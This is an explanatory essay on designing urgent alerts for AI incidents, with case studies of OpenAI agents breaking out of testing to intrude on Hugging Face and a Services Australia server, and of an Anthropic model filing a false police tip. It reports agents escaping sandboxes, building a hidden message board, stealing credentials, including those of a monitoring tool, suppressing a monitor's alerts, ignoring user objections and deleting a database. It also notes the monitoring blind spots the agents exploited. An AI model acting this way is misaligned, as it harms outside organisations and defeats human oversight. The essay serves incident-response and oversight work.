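# Designing urgent alerts about AI incidents so that human responders act in time

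## What an urgent AI alert has to achieve

An urgent AI alert is a message meant to bring a person, at any hour, to a problem with an AI system while there is still time to limit the harm. The need for these alerts has grown with the number of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In August 2026, Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity at Anthropic and OpenAI reaches a human safety reviewer. Monitors, which are programs and often AI models themselves, review most of the rest and flag what looks dangerous.

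Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday a monitor flags an AI agent that is working outside the environment its operators gave it and copying files from a server it has no reason to use. The engineer on call is asleep. This is already an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts without authorisation in a way that could cause harm. The engineer is the responder, the person with the duty and authority to act on an alert.

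Seven things have to happen for the flag to be useful. The monitor has to detect the activity. Software or a person has to decide that it merits a page, an alert meant to interrupt a responder at any hour and get an acknowledgement. The page has to reach the engineer's phone. Then the engineer has to wake, understand the message, decide what to do, and do it.

### Seven steps, seven ways to fail

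Detection fails where no monitor is running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across "most" deployment settings, including all internal settings where a model can use tools, so activity in the remaining settings raises no flag. Detection also fails when a monitor reviews the activity and doesn't flag it. As OpenAI has pointed out, long-running agents act over hours, days or weeks, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time can approve each of them and miss their combined effect.

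Deciding when to page someone mostly means discarding flags. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week, and people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. The filter can discard a transcript that needed an urgent response, or leave it in a queue until Monday.

Delivery can fail because a phone network is down, the contact list is out of date, or the message travels through a system the agent has disrupted. Some alerts also arrive incomplete. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, describes an automatic notification that carries only an identification number. The customer's software then has to fetch the details, and that request can fail if the credentials are wrong. A test that checks only whether the notification arrives would miss this failure.

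The fourth step fails if the responder's phone is on silent. The usual protection is an escalation ladder, a list of people to page in order, moving on whenever nobody acknowledges within a set time. An acknowledgement is the responder's signal that the page has arrived and somebody is handling it. If a responder taps the screen and falls asleep again, the escalation stops even though nobody is working on the incident. Even a responder who gets up will be slower and have poorer judgement for a while, an effect that researchers call sleep inertia.

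Now the engineer has to find out which agent this is, what it has touched, and whether anything is wrong. OpenAI's alerts to customers give a category of concern, but the field for the reason may be empty. Such an alert shows a need for review but does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. The engineer has to compare the agent's actions with its assigned task, and may have to find the person who assigned it, even at 3 a.m.

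An engineer who understands the situation may still hesitate, because stopping a large training run is expensive and the person with the authority to do it may be a manager who is also asleep. It helps to have a default action that happens automatically or by rule if nobody answers or nobody can decide in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

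The stop itself also has to work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, has a category for cases where people try to stop, override or take over from an agent but do not regain control. In 25 of the 42 such incidents with less autonomous systems, the agent carried on or went further after receiving the user's objection. A responder does better to cut off the agent's access or computing power than to argue with it. OpenAI warns its customers that a successfully registered block does not confirm that the agent has stopped, and does not undo anything the agent has already done.

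### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of an incident and serious harm. All seven delays have to fit inside it:

*detect + decide to page + deliver + wake + understand + decide + act < time to harm*

Response time is counted from the first sign that a monitor could have caught, which may be well before the monitor flags a problem. If a monitor checks an agent's work every half hour, up to half an hour can pass before it alerts anyone.

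Here is the Sunday incident with invented numbers. The agent first leaves its permitted environment at 2:48 a.m. and will finish copying out customers' private data at 4:03, so there are 75 minutes to stop it.

| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 12 | 3:00 |
| Decide that it merits a page | 3 | 3:03 |
| Deliver | 1 | 3:04 |
| Wake | 6 | 3:10 |
| Understand | 20 | 3:30 |
| Decide | 10 | 3:40 |
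| Act | 8 | 3:48 |

The response takes 60 minutes, which leaves 15 to spare. If the first engineer's phone is off and the escalation ladder waits 15 minutes before paging a second person who responds just as quickly, the second page goes out at 3:19 and the agent stops at 4:04, a minute too late. A rule that automatically pauses the agent after 15 minutes without an acknowledgement would stop it at about 3:19.

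Typical delays are a poor basis for this sum. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on keeping large online services running, warns against designing around averages because a good average can hide a minority of slow requests. Similarly, a plan that relies on an engineer's usual waking time of six minutes will fail on a night when waking takes twenty-five.

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Pistillo and colleagues, who divide the delay into act to flag, flag to review, and review to fix, report that OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after the review began. About nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after a person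 was already looking, and faster paging could have saved three minutes at most. The 2.5 hours include understanding, deciding and acting, so the case does not show which of them was slow.

### Who the responders are

At the company that develops the AI, security staff can revoke credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give an agent its access), close accounts and cut network connections. Researchers and safety staff know the model and the experiment, so they can better tell an odd result from a dangerous one, and they can often stop the run. OpenAI now pages both groups. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

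The developer has finer tools for a model already in public use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists them in rough order of severity: blocking particular users, limiting how much the model can produce in an hour, removing features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. All of these require that the developer still controls access, and nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

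A company that runs an agent on somebody else's model is also a responder. OpenAI asks such customers to stop sending actions to the affected agent, avoid automatically retrying the blocked work, keep the records, and have an operator review any changes already made.

The affected company can only protect its own systems, because the agent runs on computers the company does not control. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI's responders stopped the evaluation runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and locked down the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

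A government desk can warn other possible victims and put the right people in touch. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would go further by granting emergency authority, the FRONTIER Act to the Secretary of Commerce and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a surge of flags that lengthens a company's response times could be the signal for such an intervention.

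In ordinary software, the team that built a feature is usually responsible for its failures. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) argues that this doesn't hold for agents, because the fault for a harmful action may lie with the model, the person who wrote the prompt, the owner of a tool or the manager who approved the work. With this many possible responders, each can easily assume that another is handling the problem, so a company has to decide before an incident who will be alerted.

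### Pages, tickets and records

An alert, in the broad sense, is any automatic or human message that something may need action. Google sorts alerts by where they go: a page goes to a pager, a ticket to a work queue, and an email alert to a mailbox. A dashboard is a summary screen that people consult when they choose to, and Google's teams are careful never to rely on someone watching one. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of running software services) sorts messages by how soon a person must act. Some messages require immediate action. A ticket can wait a few days without damage. A log entry is kept for later diagnosis, and nobody is expected to read it unless something else prompts them to.

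A report filed for the record serves as a log entry rather than an urgent alert, however serious its contents. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes the misalignment reports that OpenAI began publishing in September 2026. These reports let outsiders study what OpenAI's models did, but they don't call anyone to respond. Problems arise when an event that needed an urgent alert is only recorded. After OpenAI's agents had been writing on an outside wiki without permission, the company said that it had filed the behaviour under research rather than security, SiliconANGLE reported. That choice determined who heard about the matter and how fast.

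A flag raised on Sunday merits paging a responder if the agent could do serious harm before anyone reads the flag on Monday and the responder could prevent that harm.

### Missed alerts and needless ones

An alert system can fail to page someone about a real incident, or page someone unnecessarily. Many monitors in effect score how suspicious an activity looks, and someone chooses the score that triggers a page. Dangerous and harmless activity overlap on that scale, so a lower threshold catches more real incidents but also flags more innocent work that resembles them. A higher threshold has the opposite effect, so reducing one error tends to increase the other unless the monitor itself changes.

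When responders miss an alert, the harm depends on what the agent does next. A single needless alert means only some lost sleep or a few hours of halted research, but many of them can lead people to miss a real one. Google describes employees who get so many pages that they begin to second-guess, skim or ignore them, including the real one, a problem known as alert fatigue. True flags can also overwhelm people. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one bad incident producing 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to read at 50 transcripts a week, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

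More evidence can reduce both errors at once, but gathering it uses some of the time available to respond. OpenAI checks in layers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. Cheap classifiers are tuned to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and slower, more expensive reviewers then examine what the classifiers flag. A random 5% of unflagged traffic goes to the reviewers too, because the company is still assessing whether the classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The threshold should also depend on the response. A pause that an engineer can lift in the morning justifies a much lower threshold than a shutdown that customers will notice.

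### Borrowed evidence

Very little research has tested alerts about AI incidents on the people who receive them. *AIR* (2026) measures how quickly software can detect and contain an incident inside an agent's own working loop, with no human to alert. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applies its criteria to ten past incidents, sorting them into "escalate", "alert" and "discard". For example, an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its code was classed as "alert". This tests the sorting, but not under time pressure. Pistillo and colleagues found outside tests of the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI but no comparable public test of the human reviewers behind them. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among the security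 work still to be done.

Much of the evidence therefore has to come from sleep laboratories, hospitals, control rooms, missile warning, telecommunications, nuclear power and software operations. People wake, misread and hesitate in much the same way whatever the alarm is about. But an AI system may differ from the machines in those fields in at least three respects.

Speed is the most obvious requirement. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. No page can help when damage happens that quickly. Only limits on what the agent could do, or a required approval beforehand, would have helped.

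The behaviour may also be unfamiliar. Google advises engineers never to trigger an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow security auditing. That is sound advice for a web service, whose failures show up as errors and delays, but an agent that has left its permitted environment may produce no errors. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* argues that most of the warning signs require an understanding of what the agent did and are "invisible to conventional alerting".

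Finally, the monitored system may be able to interfere with the alert channel. O'Brien and colleagues listed evasion of monitoring as a challenge in 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent had suppressed its monitor's alerts during routine work. The monitor kept recording findings, but no human heard of them. Responders cannot tell suppressed alerts from a lack of incidents unless the channel also carries a heartbeat, a regular test message whose absence shows that something has broken.

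## Which warnings were seen in the OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. Staff or software at the two companies detected signs of trouble at least five times before anyone linked the intrusion to OpenAI.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. This setup made the warnings harder to interpret because an agent taking such a test is supposed to hack. A responder who sees hacking still has to work out whether OpenAI asked for it.

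Most of what is known about the warnings inside OpenAI comes from the company's technical report of August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope and it did not check the company's account, so we have only the company's word for what its staff noticed and when.

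### Late May and June: two warnings at OpenAI

On Tuesday 26 May, agents in training found a way to the open internet that OpenAI had not given them. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared service meant only to supply them with software. The work continued, and OpenAI does not say which team saw this or whom it told.

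*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as letting an evaluation run, but OpenAI's own account places the May activity in training. That is worse in one respect, because a model keeps what it learns during training. A new, "highly persistent" model began training on 11 June with access to the same software service, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). This appears to be the model that later carried out most of the intrusion. If so, OpenAI had about two weeks between the team's observation and the start of that training to close the message board.

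Nobody is known to have noticed an even earlier sign at the time. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers from 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were probing for a way in, but found no sign that they had succeeded.

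The next warning was a security alert on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists this episode among the warnings on which OpenAI failed to act.

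A faster page would have made no difference on 27 June, because the tool detected the activity, the alert reached people, and they correctly identified its source. The response failed when they decided what to do about it. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The staff may have thought that odd network activity was normal for a hacking test, but that is a guess. The agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and it is unclear whether the responders knew.

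### The outage of 4 July

Late on Saturday 4 July, the agents used the software service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's responders investigated, although such an outage can look like an ordinary overload and an engineer might have just restarted the server. On Sunday they found signs that someone had taken administrator control, and at 19:50 UTC (12:50 in San Francisco) they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on Monday. They also closed the flaws they had found and told the company that makes the software.

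The server repair was quick and competent, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. A team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again only eight days before the security incident.

OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on Tuesday 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service had come online, agents reached the internet again, and this time nobody noticed. The agents soon had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used it over the following days and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

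### The weekend at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's reconstruction, confidential data first left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. At 16:07 the agents ran their first command on a worker, one of the many small units that process datasets for the site. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of one worker, they had administrative access to several of the company's computing clusters.

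Hugging Face's security software registered the attack. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of the security system produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the higher severity they deserved. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that automatic defences had blocked a series of attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up.

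These accounts disagree about which step failed. noze says nothing combined the signals into one picture while the attack was under way. Kaspersky says the correlation software did detect the attack but failed to get the attention of the people operating it, and TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* likewise says no alert reached the on-call team. Hugging Face mainly needed better detection if noze is right, but a better way to alert its responders if the other two are.

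Part of the difficulty was that each event looked minor. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that the Hugging Face team reviewed, says in a piece for the security training organisation SANS that each early probe fell below the thresholds for escalation. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising the priority of blocked attempts when their number jumps, so that hundreds of minor events can together trigger a page.

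In its disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said only that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", and did not give the hour at which a person was first alerted. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. People were therefore responding by then, almost two and a half days after the first data had left.

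The company says it has since improved its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. This is the right change after an attack that spread over a weekend, but it helps only if the software grades the signal as severe, and noze says that grading is what went wrong. Kaspersky suggests testing the whole alert path with drills at night and at weekends to see how quickly key people respond.

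### When hosted AI models refused to help

Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events, too many to read by hand in an emergency. They first tried leading commercial AI models hosted by outside companies. The requests included real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

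The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face says this let them do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It does not say how long the refusals and the switch took.

Such a delay matters because responders need to know what an intruder has taken before they can revoke it. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that fuller decoding recovered. Before that decoding, a responder could have replaced every credential the simple search found and still left most of the stolen ones working. But the refusals may not have affected how soon Hugging Face stopped the agents, since neither the company nor Lee says whether the refusals came before or after Monday's network cut-off.

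Hugging Face now advises others to have a capable model approved and running on their own machines before an incident, and Lee recommends testing it on security work in advance. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Hugging Face could also have applied beforehand to the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security teams fuller access, but had not. Either preparation is best made before an alert arrives, rather than during an attack.

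### From disclosure to connection, 16 to 20 July

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. It said that an autonomous system of agents, apparently built on a security research tool, had moved through its clusters over a weekend. OpenAI had been running agents of this kind that weekend, and they had already compromised one of OpenAI's own servers.

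OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The ExploitGym runs continued. Staff handling a supplier's security breach would understandably not think of an internal model test, particularly if they had never heard of the message board.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based), OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the software service. The alert was not about the tests, but responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and finally began stopping the runs at 17:37.

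The agents kept going during those five and a half hours. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reports no interference with the tool, but an agent with those credentials might have been able to silence the next warning. OpenAI does not say when a person first opened the alert, so it is unclear how much of the delay was spent waking somebody and how much was spent understanding the alert and deciding what to do.

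On Monday 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two. Hugging Face also told them that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. This confirmed OpenAI's role, which the company made public on 21 July.

The companies had been in contact since Friday but had not compared evidence. A fuller conversation that day would have taken little effort, and the agents did not read OpenAI's secrets until Sunday. It might still have achieved nothing, because Hugging Face may not yet have found the server's name.

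### The time budget with real dates

Suppose that serious harm began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when confidential data first left Hugging Face. The published dates then give these intervals:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | First data leaves Hugging Face | About 46 days |
| OpenAI security alert, 27 June | First data leaves Hugging Face | About 14 days |
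| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | First data leaves Hugging Face | 5 days 9 hours |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | First data leaves Hugging Face | 3 days 5 hours |
| First data leaves Hugging Face, 11 July | Agents' last recorded action there, 13 July | 2 days 10 hours |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI security alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

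Even if someone at OpenAI had read a note about the late-May observation a week late, they would still have had more than five weeks to act before the intrusion. Someone needed to take responsibility for the early warnings and decide what to do about them, and an ordinary ticket could have been enough to make that happen.

At Hugging Face, eleven and a half hours passed between the first loss of data and the first command on a worker. A responder who cut the connection in that interval could have prevented most of what followed. Kaspersky's account of blocked attempts over several days suggests that there was already activity that warranted paging someone, but nobody has shown that an alert of the right severity existed by Saturday morning.

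### Four failures, and how well the evidence supports each

OpenAI has confirmed that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, not on research workloads like the one involved in the intrusion. The journalist Harry Booth, quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI tested models on a separate system "not monitored by default". The security tool that raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July did cover the research network, but it could detect only that something odd was happening, not what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

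**The evidence that responders read a signal as an ordinary fault is weak.** The July outage is the obvious candidate, but responders opened a security incident within about a day. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI investigated and locked down the software without understanding the full scale of the problem. The responders appear to have treated the incident as a broken server to secure, when the larger problem was that the agents were willing and able to break it. The on-call staff may have made a similar mistake on 27 June by treating the activity as a normal part of a hacking test, but OpenAI has not said so.

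OpenAI has established that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know what other staff had already seen. Where the information stopped has to be inferred, and each possibility would need a different remedy. The team in May may never have reported the message board, or it may have told a manager who saw no need to take it further. The responders of 27 June may have recorded it in a closed incident that nobody reopened.

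The accounts of Hugging Face's timeline support the claim that its weekend alerts did not get a prompt human response. Blaming the weekend is an inference from the dates and from the company's promise to page people on "any day of the week". An alert graded too low could also go unanswered on a weekday. OpenAI's staff investigated its warnings of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which also came at weekends, so a lack of weekend cover does not explain OpenAI's failures.

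### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI refers here only to responding earlier, whereas the headlines of Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* and Constantin's piece refer to preventing the breach.

The argument that the warnings were clear only in hindsight is strongest for the May probing of Hugging Face. OpenAI trains models at a very large scale, and agents often find unintended ways to complete their tasks. Nobody outside the company knows how many equally strange observations came to nothing, so it is hard to say how alarming this one should have looked. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, told Reuters that the probing was a "clear warning sign", but she was judging it after the July breach.

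It is harder to argue that the later warnings were clear only in hindsight. On 27 June the responders already knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended. By 5 July others knew that somebody had taken administrator control of a server, and the credentials they revoked belonged to agents. This was enough to show that the test environment was not containing the test, even if nobody could foresee the intrusion into Hugging Face. A pause would have caused some delay to an OpenAI evaluation.

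Employees also appear to have raised the general problem before the intrusion. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. The Times had seen the messages. The employees warned of a real gap in monitoring rather than of this particular attack, but such a warning can deserve a response as much as an automated alert does.

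An earlier response alone might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI responded on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet within three days. If it had stopped the run on 27 June and restarted it after a similar repair, the attack might only have moved to another week. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests paused until someone understood how the agents were working together, or close the message board in May, before the more persistent model began its training.

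## How a warning to the Australian government sat unread in an inbox

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its earlier training and testing runs for other organisations whose systems its models had entered. In August 2026 it found that a model had broken into a server at Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Services Australia had not noticed the break-in, so OpenAI had to alert an organisation that wasn't expecting to hear from it and had no quick way to confirm the message was real.

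### From the break-in to the Prime Minister's office

OpenAI had given the model a question about government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained unauthorised access to the server behind Medicare's public statistics portal. In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, used them to reconstruct what happened next. The times below are for eastern Australia.

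The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, which was still 18 June in San Francisco. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, which was Wednesday morning in San Francisco, the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems.

Nobody at the agency saw the email until 2:12 p.m. on Friday, when the cybersecurity team did its daily check of the inbox. The team began investigating the reported flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, learned of it at 5:26 p.m. that day, and the portal went offline at 6 p.m. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email.

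| Stage | Responsible | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | OpenAI | Nearly 8 weeks at most |
| Internal record to email | OpenAI | 4 weeks or more |
| Email to first reading | Services Australia | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| First reading to ASD report | Services Australia | 4 days 3 hours |
| ASD report to portal offline | Services Australia | 34 minutes |

OpenAI took nearly 83 of the 88 and a half days between the break-in and the closure of the portal to email the agency. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one day more because it combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.) Even counting only from when OpenAI knew about the break-in, the company was responsible for more than four-fifths of the time until the portal closed. The email going unread added a day and a half.

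Services Australia still handled the urgent alert slowly. With daily checks, an email should wait about 24 hours at most, so Thursday's check probably missed this one or never took place. After the team read the email, a weekend passed before anyone tested its claim. The agency's cyber operations centre works around the clock, but in Information Age's timeline its analysts join only on Monday night.

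The delay did little known harm. The agent had finished months earlier, and deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*. But the flaw stayed open until the portal closed, and anyone else who found it could have used it. If an agent had still been inside the server, the same delay would have left it more than five days to continue.

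### What four weeks of checking achieved

OpenAI at first attributed the delay between discovering the breach and giving notice of it to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

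The notice was still inaccurate after four weeks. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. It published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the apology, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email had no reason to replace its credentials. Eight days after receiving the email, officials repeated the reassurance in a briefing for the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, and described the incident as "low impact".

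The wording may have encouraged that rating. OpenAI opened by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability" that it had identified while reviewing model activity, and signed off with "Best", as TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* noted. Someone sorting reported flaws could easily have taken this for one more. OpenAI should have said in the subject line that an AI agent had already used the flaw to get in.

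OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September and did not mention the break-in, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Altman may not have known about it. But the company also had staff in Australia, any of whom could have phoned the government during Australian office hours. ASD contacted those staff the day after it learned of the incident.

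### Real notices among the hoaxes

Gallagher admitted that the inbox was "looked at once a day" and attracted hoaxes, Tom's Hardware reported. Checking once a day is reasonable for a mailbox open to anybody. An agency that woke its engineers for every dramatic email would soon exhaust them, and a prankster could wake them repeatedly. OpenAI's message also described a kind of incident not previously known to have happened to the Australian government.

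So the sender needs a contact who is on duty and actually works for the affected organisation, and the receiver needs a way to tell a real notice from a hoax. Neither can arrange this alone during an incident.

AI agents can make the receiver's job harder by sending false messages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told the Philadelphia police through a public website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and its instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. That was the right outcome for a false tip, but if a company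 had used the same form to warn the police about its model, its message might also have been marked as spam.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met with them the next day, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Detection accounted for most of the 81 days before the police knew, with 72 days passing before Anthropic found the problem and nine more before it told them. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

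The nine days are still awkward for Anthropic. On 6 October its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, had told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify authorities there of any such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic had by then known about the Philadelphia tip for about a week. It had already stopped the test and the tip had led to nothing, so a faster notice would probably have changed little. But Anthropic also had little reason to wait, since the police found the tip in their own records once they knew what to look for.

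### Optus and the retired address

A year before the Medicare notice, the Australian telecommunications company Optus sent an urgent warning to a government mailbox that nobody was watching. Around midnight on 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus began to block calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. More than 600 calls failed, and the communications department linked the failure to three deaths, according to James Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. Customers and the industry ombudsman told Optus that calls weren't connecting, but the company did not escalate the reports. Optus and its contractor Nokia took about 13 hours to realise what was wrong, according to Newell's account of an independent review in *Optus triple-0 failure*.

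The Senate has published the emails that Optus (2025) then sent to the department. In the first, sent at 2:45 p.m., Optus reported that some customers were having trouble with emergency calls. In the second, seven minutes later, it wrote that services were back to normal and that 10 calls might have been affected.

Both emails went to an address that the department had replaced seven days earlier. SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reported that officials had warned companies about the change weeks before, but that the old mailbox sent no automatic reply. Optus had also copied the communications minister's office. The New Daily's *Optus sent triple-zero outage email to wrong address* (2025) reported that the staffer who received the copy did not pass it to the department. Officials learned of the outage when the industry regulator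 phoned at about 3:30 p.m. on Friday, nearly 25 hours after the first email.

The old mailbox evidently still worked, because the department used it on Monday to ask Optus to write to the new address. An Optus employee replied within five minutes: "I will add this email to our database." Optus could have prevented the mistake by updating its records in time, or the department could have done so by forwarding mail from the old address to the new one.

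The service was already working again by the time of the second email, so reading the emails promptly would not have restored it. An official who opened them on Thursday would also have believed the failure was about one-sixtieth of its real size. Kerry Schott's independent review criticised Optus for notifying emergency services, regulators and government late, but Schott called the length of the outage and the failure to act on early warnings "the real tragedy", according to The Edge Singapore.

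Chisholm told the Senate that Optus notified the department at 2:45 p.m. on Thursday. This is correct only if "notified" means that Optus had sent the warning.

### Getting through to somebody on duty

Organisations can prepare for an incident by keeping a directory of emergency contacts. An entry should name a role rather than a person, because people leave and go on holiday. It should give a phone number, a backup, the hours when somebody answers, and the date someone last tested it. A test message requiring a reply would have exposed Optus's outdated record if someone had sent it in the week before the outage.

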